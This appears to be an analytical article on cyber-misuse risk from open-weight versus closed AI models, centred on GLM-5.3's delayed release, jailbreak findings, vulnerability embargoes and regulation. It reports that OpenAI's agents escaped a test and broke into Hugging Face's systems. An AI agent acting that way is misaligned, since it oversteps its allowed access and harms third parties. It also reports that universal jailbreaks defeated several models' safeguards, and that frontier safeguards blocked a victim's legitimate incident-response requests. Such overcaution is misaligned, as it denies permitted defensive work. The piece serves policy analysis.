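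Safeguards make closed models harder to misuse, but how much harder depends on the company. The safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, The Next Web reports. Other companies' models gave way more easily. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and Far.ai, also a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them when it tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from xAI. A jailbreak of Anthropic's new models also prompted the export controls in June. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, so an attacker who depends on one may lose access at any time.

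Open-weight models have weaker safeguards from the start. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. Testers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Claude's developer, report that the methods that defeated those safeguards failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Open weights mainly give attackers privacy, because no company would be watching how they use the model. That matters most to people who expect someone to be looking for them. Saxe argues that no single task holds criminal groups back, but that AI they run themselves could help with many stages of a break-in at once.

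The lag matters less to governments. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models it hasn't disclosed. A state with such models has no reason to wait for a public release. The lag therefore protects mainly against attackers who have no strong model of their own and are afraid to use someone else's.

### The dispute over release

AISI values open-weight models for privacy and research, and its own staff depend on them for some safety work. But it also says that releasing a model with strong hacking skills creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It thinks that combining measures in training, auditing and access could reduce the risk considerably, though none of them guarantees safety.

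Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic give a sharper warning, concluding that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders. Anthropic competes with free models, so its commercial interest is a reason to check its findings, but others have reached similar ones about Z.ai's models. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's main complaint about open weights used to be the theft of intellectual property. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for safety tests of all powerful models, which would include the company's own.

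OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning on 17 August, writing that open-weight models with skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier.

Hugging Face's response to that break-in is the best evidence for Clem Delangue's view that open models help defenders. According to Axios, the company turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help. Requests from someone investigating an attack can look a lot like requests from someone carrying one out. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some restrictions for verified security professionals, but it is of little use to a company that hasn't joined before the attack.

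Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", since attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Hugging Face case isn't really a rebuttal, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to investigate a break-in but far weaker at building exploits than GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Delangue's argument is strong for releasing models like GLM-5.2 but weaker for models that are much better at building exploits.

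In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reconsiders his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. He had expected more incidents, but saw them as an acceleration of what was already happening. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible harm.

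A run of serious vulnerabilities followed in October. On 30 October Lambert still largely held to the claim, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software.

Glasswing partners had been fixing flaws for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, so we can't infer from its release what an April release would have done. If little happened afterwards, models at this level may be less dangerous than people feared, or the head start may have worked. Lambert's evidence fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to hold back the next such model.

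### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai's delay accounts for 14 of the 143 days between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists protections that Z.ai says it added, including systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training comes with the weights, and users can undo it.

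The delay was also too short for the vulnerabilities Z.ai itself had found. More than 2,300 of them were still under embargo in mid-August. If Z.ai had reported them all by the launch on 14 August and followed the 90-day convention, maintainers would have had until 12 November to fix them. The weights came out 76 days before that, and anyone who downloaded them could use the same model to look for the same flaws.

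Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, so even a short delay could allow some useful repairs. But maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle would have gained little from receiving more.

A delay that allowed 90 days for fixes and 45 days for updates would have kept the weights private until 27 December. Z.ai had taken less than two months to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so the model might well have been obsolete by then. Few companies would take that risk on their own, and a rival could make the delay pointless by releasing a similar model first. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their strongest hacking models for longer because they still earn money from approved customers.

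The delay may still be useful as a precedent, because a company that has delayed one release for safety will find it harder to argue that delays are impossible. The Concordia AI researcher who called the delay a first for a Chinese laboratory also saw it as a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Longer delays would probably require an agreement among several developers, or a law.

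### Rules for open-weight releases

Government action in 2026 affected closed models more than open-weight ones, which are harder to control. The June export controls took effect quickly because Anthropic could switch off its own service, but they also took a tool away from defenders. One security researcher told Axios that, as Chinese models improve, restricting American ones could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate threats.

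As of August, the White House's voluntary framework provided for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models and reportedly left out open-source ones. Axios reported that month that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models too. Even if it covered open models, a voluntary American scheme would have limited influence on Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

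China is better placed to act but has other priorities. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, said in The Next Web that the country's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In that case, the developers must assess and reduce the risk. GLM-5.3's licence might not qualify as open-source, because it includes a security review for the largest resellers.

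Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is probably true over several years, but a delay of a few months can still protect people if someone uses it to fix software. At the rate open-source projects handled Anthropic's reports between May and November, an extra week meant about 23 more repairs and about 150 new reports.
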